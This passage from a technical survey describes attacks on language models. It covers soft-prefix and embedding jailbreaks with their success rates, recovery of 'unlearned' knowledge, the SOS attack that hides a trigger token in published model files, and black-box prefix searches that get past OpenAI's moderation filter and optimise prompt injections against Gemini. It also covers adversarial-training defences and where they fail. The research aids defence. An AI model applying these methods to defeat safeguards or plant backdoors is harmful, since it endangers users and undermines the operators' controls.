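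In another test, the vector made the models produce one fixed sentence, whatever the question. On one set of 1,000 questions, Vicuna-7B gave that sentence word for word 999 times. An attacker could use this to spread false claims. The pirate test showed that a vector can also change the style of an answer while its content still depends on the question.

Schwinn and colleagues trained their vectors to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, and put no limit on the vectors' size. They checked the model's reply 20 times during training and counted the attack on a request as successful if any of those replies was harmful. By this measure, the attack succeeded on every request for Llama-3-70B and for five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which had circuit breakers. On the smaller models it took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, while every text attack they tried took more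 than 200 seconds.

Those vectors were trained separately for each request. Schwinn and colleagues also trained one set on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. This set succeeded on 91.6% of the unseen requests for Llama 2, and on 97.5% and 96.25% for the two models with circuit breakers. An attacker could therefore train such vectors once and reuse them on new requests.

The vectors had no direct equivalent in text, and replacing each with the nearest real token did not produce a working attack. But with the vectors in its input, Llama 2 wrote jailbreaks for other requests, which it normally refused to do. With 200 of these text jailbreaks per request, the success rate was 43.6%.

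### Recovering "unlearned" knowledge

Unlearning methods edit a trained model to remove specific knowledge without retraining it from scratch. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. The original model answered 19 of 55 questions correctly, and the edited one answered 2. The edited model answered 17 correctly when given vectors trained only to produce an opening that did not contain the answer.

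The comparison is skewed in the attack's favor, because an attack counted as successful if the right answer appeared in any of 20 attempts. Drawing 100 random replies to each question without any vectors recovered the answers to 27.8% of the questions, compared with 30.9% for the attack, so much of the knowledge could apparently be recovered by repeated sampling alone.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, raised the more basic objection that trained vectors can make a model produce text it never learned. They trained vectors directly on the expected answers to questions from TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. The original Llama 2, which had never seen these authors, needed an average of 3.07 vectors to give an answer. A version trained on the facts needed 2.95, and seven versions that had then "unlearned"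 them needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant.

In another test, a single vector made a model produce a string of 150 random characters. A correct answer obtained with trained vectors may therefore come from the vectors rather than the model.

This objection is weaker against vectors that were not trained on the answers being tested. When Schwinn and colleagues trained one set of vectors on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions and tested it on the rest, it still recovered 28.6%. Those vectors could hardly have contained the answers to questions left out of their training. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) took the same precaution, using only attacks that had to work across many questions.

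### Stricter tests

The perfect scores from 2024 depended partly on how Schwinn and colleagues counted successes. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reran the attack and counted it as successful only if two language models both classified the final reply as harmful. On the 520 requests of AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the success rate ranged from 18% to 49% across four models and was highest on Llama 2.

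On Llama-3.2-3B, 83% of replies to the attack contained no phrase from a standard list of refusals, but both judges found the reply harmful in only 18% of cases. Many of the replies without a listed phrase were repetitive text, empty headings, or late refusals that used different wording.

Li and colleagues also introduced a stronger attack, which changes the embeddings of the request itself instead of adding vectors. The attacker needs the tokenizer, the embedding layer, forward passes, and gradients at the request's embeddings. A penalty keeps the changes small, so converting each embedding to its nearest token gives back the exact original request. The attack scored between 72% and 79% on AdvBench under the same two judges.

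Part of that gain came from extra attempts. If the reply still contained a refusal phrase, the attacker tried again with a different target output, up to four times. On Llama 2, the share of replies without refusal phrases rose from 22% after the first attempt to 60% after the fourth. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the new attack scored only 38% to 50%.

Dubey and colleagues also ran the older attack, which succeeded on an average of 81% of requests across their six models. On Mistral-7B it succeeded on only 70%, while plain requests with the same number of attempts succeeded on 99%. The trained vectors made the model less likely to give a harmful answer, which suggests that the attack was poorly tuned for that model. A low success rate can result from the attacker's settings rather than the model's safety.

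### Why not simply fine-tune?

Attackers who have a model's weights can change them, but one reason to keep the model frozen and train vectors instead is that it takes fewer resources. Schwinn and colleagues found that 50 iterations of fine-tuning on Llama 2 gave a success rate of 88.8% on unseen requests, while their trained vectors reached the same rate after 9 iterations and 91.6% after 20. Training the vectors also used less memory and required no examples of harmful answers.

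But fine-tuning also takes little compute, and it is often more effective. Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B from which they had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five text attacks. The fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised the score on a multiple-choice biology test by more than 25 percentage points.

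One of those methods was representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breakers. It reduced the biology test score from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best text attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best attack with access to activations or weights raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning is the obvious choice for an attacker who wants to recover removed knowledge on their own computer.

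An attacker has more reason to use a soft prefix when they don't control the computer running the model. On a shared server that accepts embeddings, a customer can attach a prefix to their own requests but can't alter the shared weights. If they train the prefix on a local copy, that copy has to be the same model as the server's or a close relative, because vectors trained for one model often fail on another. Attacking the server is still useful to someone who wants its computing power or access to private data or tools connected to it. Someone who only wants harmful text could get it from the local copy.

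Operators have a similar reason to keep the weights frozen. Yang and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model for one application could make it worse for the others that share it. To prevent system prompt leaks, they instead add a soft prompt after the developer's instruction to keep the system prompt secret, and train it to draw the model's attention back to that instruction. The soft prompt resisted leaks about as well as the best existing defences while making the applications over 33% more usable on average.

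A third reason is that an attacker may want to reach other people. In the SOS attack, the attacker stores the trained vector in the model's embedding table, as the embedding of a rarely used token, and publishes the model file. The token then triggers the attack wherever it appears, so anyone can launch the attack with text alone, without embedding access. One row of the victim's embedding table has changed, so the model is not quite frozen, but all its layers are the same as before.

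Many people download models from such unofficial sources. Yang, Backes and colleagues counted 248,317 downloads in March 2024 for one user's compressed version of Llama 2. An attacker could publish a fine-tuned model in the same way, but fine-tuning tends to affect ordinary behaviour too. The SOS models matched the originals on a standard set of language tests because those tests did not contain the trigger. A filter that removes unlikely words caught the trigger 99% of the time when it was an isolated accented letter, but as little as 3% of the time when it was an ordinary word of thanks.

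### Training models to resist

Defenders can also use embedding attacks. Adversarial training is slow with text attacks, because each one takes a long search. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the search with gradient descent on embeddings. For each harmful request x, they find a small change δ to its embeddings that makes a harmful reply ŷ more likely. They then adjust the weights θ so that, with this change in place, a refusal y becomes more likely and the harmful reply less so:

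minimise the average of −log P(y | x + δ; θ) + log P(ŷ | x + δ; θ).

A further term rewards normal answers to ordinary requests, since otherwise the model might learn to refuse everything. The whole procedure used 299 times less computation than an earlier method that trained on GCG attacks. A later method, *MixAT* (2025), combines these embedding changes with rewritten text.

However, the changes used in training are small. Xhonneux and colleagues limited each one to between 5% and 10% of the length of a typical embedding. A soft prefix adds new vectors of any length, so a model that resists the small changes may still be vulnerable to a soft prefix. Most evaluations of these defences don't test this because they use text attacks.

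The defences work well against the kinds of text attack that developers expected. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) improved them in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* by giving more weight to the examples that the model handles worst. An example's weight is proportional to e^(loss/τ), so a smaller τ favours hard examples more. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3 and τ = 1, the harder one gets 88% of the weight instead of half. On Mistral-7B, the reweighting cut the average success rate of four kinds of text attack from 44% to 21% for one training method and from 10% to about 6% for another. With one version, Llama-3-8B resisted every attack but answered only 65% of harmless requests.

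Models find it harder to resist attacks that use unfamiliar text. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested several defended versions of Llama-3-8B with prompts from a diffusion language model, which can take a harmful reply and generate a natural request that might lead to it. The table shows each attack's success rate on 100 harmful requests.

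| Defence on Llama-3-8B | GCG | Diffusion-written prompts | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 98 | 100 |
| Embedding changes (Xhonneux and colleagues) | 4 | 88 | 88 |
| Changes to internal activations | 9 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 92 | 94 |
| Embedding changes and text (*MixAT*) | 4 | 77 | 77 |
| Embedding changes on diffusion-written prompts | 8 | 32 | 36 |

The last row is the defence that Hu and colleagues proposed, in which training on diffusion-written prompts and adding embedding changes both matter. When they trained on the prompts without embedding changes, those prompts succeeded only 23% of the time, but an attack that makes many random edits to a request still worked in 88% of cases. With embedding changes added, the random-edit attack never worked. On Qwen2.5-14B, the full defence reduced the rate at which any of the five attacks succeeded to 18%,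 but the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered also fell, from 75% to 46%.

Direct tests with embedding attacks are less encouraging. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported an attack success rate of only 15.7% on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the test on the same two models. Using signed gradient descent and starting from the embeddings of a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. When Schwinn and Geisler also generated 20 replies per request during training and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful, both rates reached 100%.

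Training against changes to internal activations did not stop stronger attacks either. Che and colleagues added this training to one of their unlearning methods, and the resulting model scored 32% on the biology test. The best attack on activations or weights raised the score back to 64%, compared with 57% for the same unlearning method without the extra training.

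## How much a prefix can make a frozen model do

A prefix attack can fail because no permitted prefix works, or because the attacker didn't find one that does. An output is *reachable* for a given request if some permitted prefix makes the frozen target produce it, even if nobody could find that prefix in practice.

An internal state, like an output, is reachable if some prefix leads the model to compute the activations that make it up. Many different states can lead to the same output, so an attacker may get a harmful reply without recreating the state that produced a similar reply in someone else's experiment.

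### Single tokens and short text prefixes

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied the idea of reachability from control theory to language models. They tested whether putting up to ten tokens in front of Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens could make a chosen token the model's most probable next one. For prefixes of four or more tokens, they searched with GCG, which needs gradients and therefore white-box access.

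On 5,000 passages, prefixes could make each of three models produce the token that really came next more than 97% of the time. That figure includes many easy cases, because language models often predict the real next word without help. When the target was any of the model's 75 most probable next tokens, the rate was at least 85%. For targets drawn evenly from the model's whole probability ranking, it fell to 46% on Falcon-7B.

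All of these rates are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prefix exists. When the searches succeeded, improbable tokens needed prefixes about as long as probable ones did, and four tokens or fewer were enough to make some of the least probable tokens the most probable. A low initial probability therefore does little to prevent a prefix from forcing a single token.

Longer outputs are harder to reach because they can far outnumber the available prefixes. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ ten-token prefixes and 2³²⁰ possible twenty-token outputs. If the model always picks its most probable token, each prefix produces one output, so ten-token prefixes can reach at most one in 2¹⁶⁰ of the twenty-token outputs. However, nearly all of those outputs are gibberish that an attacker wouldn't want.

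### What one trained vector can hold

An attacker who can choose embedding vectors has many more options than one who can only choose tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) changed the embeddings of the first *a* tokens of a random context until the model continued with *t* random tokens chosen in advance. He put no limit on the size of the changes, so the attack amounts to replacing those *a* tokens with a soft prefix. The attack requires gradients at the embedding layer.

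The longest output that he could force in half of his attempts grew in proportion to the number of vectors:

t_max = κa.

The constant κ was 24 for a model with 70 million parameters and 128 for one with 1.4 billion. It depended more on vector length than on the number of parameters, but not reliably. Phi-1, whose vectors are as long as the 1.4-billion-parameter model's, had a κ of only 43.

On the 70-million-parameter model, Fort also tried replacing tokens with other tokens, and needed about eight input tokens to force one output token. Each vector thus controlled about 200 times as much output as a token. But a vector of 512 16-bit numbers contains about 500 times as many bits as a token, so tokens were slightly more effective per bit. This suggests that a text-only interface weakens an attacker mainly by leaving them fewer inputs to choose from. The true gap between vectors and tokens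 may be smaller than 200-fold, because Fort chose the tokens one at a time without revising earlier choices, and a better search might have needed fewer.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per text to make a frozen model reproduce that text. They counted a text as stored if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly, given the correct tokens before each one. The table shows how many output tokens one vector could control, with Fort's results in the first column of numbers and those of Kuratov and colleagues in the other two.

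| Model | Random tokens, half of attempts succeed | Random words, 99% correct | Book text, 99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 36 | 65 | 80 |
| Pythia-410M | 70 | 72 | 96 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 128 | 139 | 160 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | 316 | 512 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | – | 460 | 1,024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 792 | 1,568 |

The two studies used different tests, but their results agree closely for the two larger Pythia models. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 7,168 tokens.

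Book text takes up less of a vector's capacity than random words because the model can predict much of it unaided. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much the vector reduced the model's total uncertainty about a text, the same negative log-probability that attackers minimise. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction was about 4,900 on books, 4,800 on recent fan fiction and 4,500 on random words. The model could reproduce a text with the vector if its uncertainty without the vector was below that amount. This limit is well below the vector's theoretical capacity. One vector for Llama-3.2-1B has 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 tokens, but it added only about 426 correct tokens on book text.

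Someone who wants harmful information gains nothing by storing it in a vector, because they must already have the text to train the vector. Exact control of a model's output is more useful for attacking other people, as in the SOS attack.

These capacities are for one vector forcing one output. When Fort trained single perturbations to force a different random output in each of n contexts, the length they could force in each context fell to κa/n. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, one vector could force about 128 tokens in one context, but only about 16 in each of eight. A jailbreak requires related behaviour on every request, not unrelated strings, so it needn't become harder at that rate. Schwinn and colleagues' reusable vectors worked on most requests they had not been trained on.

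### Behaviours the model already has

A jailbreak prefix doesn't have to specify the words of the reply if the model can supply them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Safety training makes α small, but a prompt can raise it again by acting as evidence about which component is producing the text. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad component are

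α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

The attacker fills the prompt with sentences that P₋ would produce. The proof assumes that each one raises the logarithm of the second ratio by at least β on average. After n sentences the odds are then roughly αe^(βn), which eventually becomes large however small α is. Suppose a score from −1 to +1 measures behaviour, and the bad component never averages above some negative level γ. A prompt of

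(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/β

sentences is then enough to bring the whole model's average below γ + ε.

For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. When log 1/α is 18, the bad component's weight α is about one in 66 million. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are enough to bring out that component when log 1/α is 18, and seven are enough when it is 30.

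Two common protections only increase the length of the prompt an attacker needs. If the provider samples n replies and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences, which is less than one sentence for n = 100 and β = 5. If the provider puts a protective instruction first, the required length grows in proportion to the instruction's length.

Nobody can extract the true components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and prompted the original chat model with the copy's sentences. The chat model's behaviour score turned negative after roughly three sentences, and a protective instruction delayed this by about one sentence. The tests covered disagreeable statements and hostility to immigration, not dangerous instructions. The finished prompts are ordinary text, but to build them this way an attacker needs a copy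 of the model to fine-tune.

The theorem requires the model to give bad behaviour a non-zero probability, which is easy to satisfy because a softmax gives every possible text some probability. But it also requires a component that stays bad after every possible prompt, and whose sentences keep distinguishing it from the good component. Safety training could make the two components harder to distinguish. If a model has learned from conversations in which users write hostile text and the assistant answers politely, hostile text in the prompt is weak evidence of how the assistant will reply. In that case β is close to zero, and the required prompt may be longer than the model can accept.

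The theorem also covers only behaviours already in the mixture, so it doesn't apply to the tasks that Genewein and colleagues argue require new weights.

### What attention puts out of reach

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found a limit that holds even for trained vectors at every layer. If sⱼ is the attention score of a token j in the request, its weight in the presence of a prefix is

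exp(sⱼ) / (Σ exp(s) over the request + Σ exp(s) over the prefix).

The prefix appears only in the softmax denominator, which is the same for every token, so the ratio between the weights of two request tokens j and k is exp(sⱼ − sₖ) with or without a prefix. If the two tokens get 75% and 25% of the attention, a prefix that takes 80% of the attention leaves them with 15% and 5%, still three to one. Fine-tuning can change or reverse that ratio because it alters the matrices that produce the scores. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* concludes that soft prompts and prefix-tuning are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning.

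The limit that Petrov and colleagues describe holds within a single layer and is weaker in deep models, where Wang and colleagues found that longer prefixes changed attention patterns more than shorter ones. Wang and colleagues doubt that it explains why prefix-tuning performs poorly in practice.

Bhargava and colleagues prove a different limit for one attention layer, based on the prefix's length. They measure the part of the layer's output for the request alone that is perpendicular to the output the attacker wants. If that part is longer than kγ at any position, no prefix of k vectors can cancel it. Here γ is a number computed from the layer's weights and inputs, and is different from Wolf and colleagues' γ. If the perpendicular part has length 3 and γ = 0.5, the theorem rules out prefixes of up to five vectors but not six. The value of γ grows with the largest size allowed for the prefix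 vectors. Token embeddings have a fixed maximum size, but the theorem gives no limit for an attacker who can submit vectors of any size, because they can make γ as large as they like.

An attacker with access to every layer can make a frozen model do anything that an attacker with access to only the embedding layer can. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves this for causal models. In these models, prefix positions attend only to one another, so their states at each layer depend on the prefix alone. The attacker can compute their keys and values once and insert them at each layer with the same effect, as long as the request's tokens keep the same position numbers. The argument fails for models with bidirectional attention because the prefix's states also depend on the request.

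### Networks that can imitate any function

Other proofs show that a prefix can make a frozen network approximate practically any function. Despite the apparent conflict, they are compatible with Petrov and colleagues' result because the prefix's contribution depends on the query. Suppose each prefix position holds a key and an answer. A query that closely matches the third key puts most of its weight there and retrieves the third answer. With enough entries, this lookup table can approximate any continuous function without changing the relative weights of the request's tokens.

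*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) applies this approach to a single attention layer with random, untrained weights. The soft prompt makes the layer imitate kernel regression, which predicts a value by averaging stored examples and giving nearby ones more weight. The method can approximate any function that varies gradually enough with its input. Greater accuracy requires more vectors, larger vectors or a wider network.

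*On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes an earlier result that needs only one attention head, but the network's depth must grow in proportion to the sequence length. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), short prompts are enough for an eight-layer transformer with a special activation function in its first layer.

An attacker can't choose the depth or activation function of a released model. Hsu and Lai's result covers random weights, but only for a single layer. These proofs therefore don't show that a prefix of practical length could make a particular chat model do any task. In Li and Liang's experiments, results improved as prefixes grew to 200 positions for summarising and 10 for turning tables into text, then got slightly worse.

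Text prefixes are more limited. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers through text prefixes whose length grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the answers. A text prefix much shorter than the task usually doesn't help, and one much longer is likely to make the model give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token.

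Yu and colleagues also show that finding a prefix that works on new questions takes at least about as many examples as the prefix has tokens. These results all concern arbitrary sets of questions and answers. An attacker who wants a model to stop refusing needs the prefix to do much less, because the model can already write the answers.

### Steered states that no text can reach

*Activation steering* is a white-box technique that adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Removing the direction associated with refusal, for example, can make a chat model answer requests that it would normally refuse. Researchers often take such results as evidence that safety training is fragile. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether any text could put the model in the same internal state. They argue that almost surely none could, in four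 steps:

1. Prompts are countable, because they are finite sequences from a finite vocabulary. They therefore reach only a countable set of points in a continuous space of activations.
2. Different prompts almost surely give different activations. This comes from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. The squared distance between two prompts' activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation has no chance of hitting. Ordinary training for a finite number of steps preserves this property.
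3. The same reasoning applies to the distance between a steered activation and the activation that some other prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which this distance isn't zero, so a match has probability zero.
4. A countable number of events with zero probability still has zero probability in total, so almost surely no prompt matches.

Researchers usually compute practical steering vectors from the model itself, as the difference between its average activations on two sets of prompts, so these vectors aren't random. A second theorem covers them if the prompts in the two sets vary in length and wording. A third covers vectors chosen to make the activations match at one position, and shows that the activations almost surely differ at the next.

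"Almost surely" refers here to the random draw of the model's weights, and the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so two states that differ in theory could coincide in practice. Mishra and colleagues leave this case open, although they saw the same pattern in a model compressed to four bits per weight.

The experiments used three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. For each model, steering removed refusal on ten harmful requests and added an "evil" persona on ten general questions. An inversion algorithm tried every vocabulary token at each position to find one that produced the observed activation. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on every steered prompt. The nearest tokens mostly spelled out the original request, which produced the usual unsteered reply.

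That algorithm considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so it can't rule out a match when a prefix is added. To test prefixes, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new harmful request. On the Llama model, adding more examples moved the activations further from the steered ones, even as the attack began to succeed.

Trained soft prefixes of 1 to 15 vectors also failed to reproduce the steered replies. The theorem doesn't cover soft prefixes because the set of possible vectors is uncountable, but a rough count of adjustable numbers and conditions suggests that exact matches would be rare for them too. Four vectors of length d give the attacker 4d numbers to adjust, while matching the states at all 20 positions of a request in one layer imposes 20d conditions, so a solution would be a coincidence. This count doesn't rule out a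 match for prefixes at least as long as the request.

### From unreachable states to security

Mishra and colleagues conclude that successfully steering a model by changing its activations doesn't prove that a text attack exists. In one test, they used a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist such changes. Steering still succeeded on 91% of 572 harmful requests, while a simple attack that fixed the first word of the reply succeeded on none. They call the second attack black-box, but it requires control over the start of the reply.

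The theorem doesn't show that models are safe from text, however, because an attacker doesn't need an exact match. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, so they can't come arbitrarily close to every state, but the theorem gives no minimum distance. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for future work.

A prefix may not need to bring the model close to a steered state either. A model's logits change continuously with its internal state, so if the most probable token has a clear lead, all sufficiently similar states give the same token. Very different states can give it too. Harmful replies therefore come from whole regions of state space, and a prefix only has to reach one of them. The 64-example prefixes produced harmful replies from the Llama model without bringing it close to the steered states.

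Fixing the first word of the reply raised the success rate of harmful requests on the undefended Llama-3-8B from 4% to 93%. The rate was 99% with steering. These rates count any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so they probably overstate how much usable harmful text the attacks produced.

Even the defended model's score of zero applies to only one simple attack. Prompts that Hu and colleagues generated with a diffusion model nearly always succeeded against a Llama-3-8B with the same kind of defence. To show that a model is secure against text, one would have to show that no prompt leads to any of its harmful regions, or at least that attackers can't find one that does.

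### Prefixes that exist but are hard to find

A working prefix can be hard to find even when it is known to exist. Yu and colleagues show that deciding whether a text prefix of reasonable length exists for a given task is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Running the model quickly checks a proposed prefix, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The result assumes that the searcher has the whole transformer, so white-box access doesn't remove the difficulty.

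This result concerns the hardest cases. The proof builds special transformers that encode logic puzzles, but Bhargava and colleagues' results show that searches on ordinary language models are often much easier.

Those searches relied on access that many attackers don't have. Bhargava and colleagues used gradients to find their longer prefixes. Fort trained vectors with gradients, as did Kuratov and colleagues, and Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the target. Fort's token search needed the target's loss but not its gradients. To force one output token on the 70-million-parameter model, it tried every vocabulary entry at each of about twelve positions, which took roughly 600,000 loss evaluations.

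## Text prefixes found from scores, losses or replies

Most services accept only text, so an attacker's prefix must be made of real tokens. Because tokens can't be adjusted gradually like vectors, the attacker has to propose replacements, test each one, and keep the best.

Depending on the attacker's access, researchers have ranked the replacements using gradients, token probabilities, a noisy loss or replies alone. Success has fallen less than one might expect as the signal became less informative.

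### Ranking substitutions with gradients

A 20-token prefix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens offers 640,000 ways to change a single token. Testing them all takes 640,000 forward passes, and that is only one step of the search. A gradient gives a rough estimate for all of them at once. If g is the gradient of the loss at one position's embedding, then replacing token a with token b changes the loss by about

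g · (e_b − e_a),

where e_a and e_b are the two tokens' embeddings.

The toy model used earlier for soft prefixes shows how rough this estimate is. The prefix started at (0, 0), where the loss was 0.97 and the gradient was (−0.31, 0.31). For a replacement token with the embedding (1, −1), the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.62, but it falls by 0.50. For a token at (4, 0), the formula predicts a fall of 1.24, which is more than the entire loss, but the actual fall is 0.77. The formula ranks these two tokens correctly but overestimates both falls, because it is accurate only for small changes and swapping one token for another is rarely a small change. In a deep network, the estimates can also put candidates in the wrong order.

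Some earlier attacks optimised embeddings freely and converted them to tokens at the end. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, note that this worked on small models but not reliably on large ones. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, stays with real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. Each round has four steps:

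1. Run the model on the current text followed by the wanted output, and compute the gradient at every position the attacker controls.
2. Use the gradients to shortlist promising replacements at each position.
3. Draw a sample of these replacements, make each one separately, and measure the true loss.
4. Keep the version with the lowest loss.

For a jailbreak, the target output is usually an agreeable opening phrase. AutoPrompt, an older method, chose one position in advance and searched for a better token there. GCG considers all positions together, which made it much more effective for the same amount of computation.

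In their tests on open models, Hayase and colleagues measured the loss of 512 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, or up to 256,000 candidates for one target output. Only the first two steps of the method need the model's weights, so someone who can measure a loss in another way can still carry out the last two.

### Token probabilities instead of gradients

Hayase and colleagues replaced the gradient with a surrogate, a smaller model that they ran on their own computer. The surrogate scored 8,192 candidates per round, and they sent only the best 32 to the target. The attacker had to be able to send text, read token probabilities and set a logit bias. At the time, setting a logit bias made it possible to read the probability of any chosen token.

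The attack targeted a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that continues text instead of holding a conversation. It tried to make the model produce each of 574 harmful strings word for word, which is harder than getting it to comply with a request in its own words. AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm mentioned earlier, got the much weaker Vicuna-7B to produce only one of these strings. The new attack got GPT-3.5 to produce 79.6% of them with a limit of 10 cents per string, and 86.0% with a limit of 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80.

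Hayase and colleagues say that their tests on open models used nearly 400 times as many queries as their tests on GPT-3.5, which implies that they could score at most about 650 candidates per string on GPT-3.5. Scoring each candidate took several calls to the service because the attacker had to recover the probability of each token in the string separately.

Much of the success came from a good starting point. The search began with the wanted string, repeated to fill the 20 available tokens, and for 28% of the strings this starting text worked without any changes. When the search began with random tokens instead, it succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings.

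The attack worked for 97.9% of strings that had 20 tokens or fewer, and much less often for longer ones. With a 40-token input and a larger budget, it also worked for all 39 of the longer strings that had failed, at an average cost of 41 cents. Fort's token search needed about eight input tokens for every output token, but it targeted random outputs rather than ordinary sentences, and the input here had room for a copy of each sentence.

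Hayase and colleagues also found that the attack does not need a surrogate model. Their second version tries one random token replacement at each position, finds the position where this helped most, and then tries more tokens there. With gradients, this version needed about half as many loss measurements on Vicuna-7B as the original GCG. With purely random replacements and no gradients, it still did about 30% better than the original GCG.

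The gradient helps surprisingly little in a token search for text prefixes, because it only improves the shortlist of candidates, which the attacker has to measure anyway. For a soft prefix of 81,920 numbers, by contrast, replacing one gradient can take tens of thousands of loss measurements.

The same approach worked on OpenAI's moderation service, a safety filter that returned a score for each category of harmful content. The attacker searched for a suffix that lowered the sum of the scores. A single 20-token suffix, found with 20 example strings and 2,000 requests, got 99.2% of 554 other harmful strings past the filter. About a third of the strings in the full set passed without any suffix.

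These results describe interfaces as they were in early 2024. In March of that year, OpenAI changed its interface so that the logit bias no longer affected the probabilities it returned. An attacker could still find a token's probability by trying different biases, as described earlier, but this took many more queries. Repeated queries also gave slightly different probabilities, and when the researchers retried their successful inputs, about 90% worked again.

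### A noisy loss from a fine-tuning service

Some providers that return no token probabilities let customers fine-tune a model and report the training loss. *Fun-tuning* showed that this loss can guide a search for text that successfully attacks the original model. The attacker uses the fine-tuning service only to obtain these losses, not to get a fine-tuned model. The attack targeted Google's Gemini models, and the attacker could send text and read the replies and reported losses.

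The reported loss was an imperfect substitute for the one the attacker wanted. Experiments suggested that for an input x and a wanted output y, it was roughly

K(x) − log P(y | x),

where K(x) is an unknown quantity that depends only on the input. If K were the same for every input, it would make no difference to the ranking. But every change to the attacker's text also changes x, and K with it. For a long output, the second term is so large that K hardly matters, and the reported loss tracked the true one almost perfectly. For a short output, K can reverse the order of two similar candidates. When the researchers used the reported loss to choose the best of ten candidates for a short answer, it usually picked one of the top few, but not always the best.

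The service also returned the losses in scrambled order, and the researchers could restore it only approximately, with 7 to 8% of the positions wrong.

They tested the attack on 40 prompt injections from PurpleLlama, a public benchmark by Meta. The attack optimised a 20-token prefix and a 20-token suffix around each handwritten instruction, which stayed unchanged. GPT-4o judged the replies, counting any that revealed the hidden instruction to the user as a failure. The table gives success rates in percent.

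| Target | Handwritten injection | Search guided by random numbers | Search guided by the reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5 | 61.3 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5 | 43.8 | 65.3 |

The middle column matters most for judging how much the losses helped. It shows the same search with the losses replaced by random numbers, and success still rose by 16 to 19 points. Each injection's score was the best from any round, so even a search without real losses had many chances to find a prefix that worked. The losses account for a little over half of the total gain.

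Each injection took 90 fine-tuning requests, or about 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fine-tuning was free at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10. The attacks succeeded in only about 10 to 20% of cases where the injected instruction tried to send the user to a fake password page.

Google had reported much lower success rates for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its genetic algorithms, with internal access and 15 million queries, made the model disclose sensitive information in at most 9% of cases. The two results are not directly comparable, because Google was searching for one text that would work everywhere, while *Fun-tuning* optimised a separate text for each injection.

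The researchers told Google about the attack in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted the service's settings so that customers could no longer match the reported losses to individual inputs. *Fun-tuning* argues that such limits also hurt honest developers, who use the same settings and need the loss to see whether their training is working.

### Comparisons instead of scores

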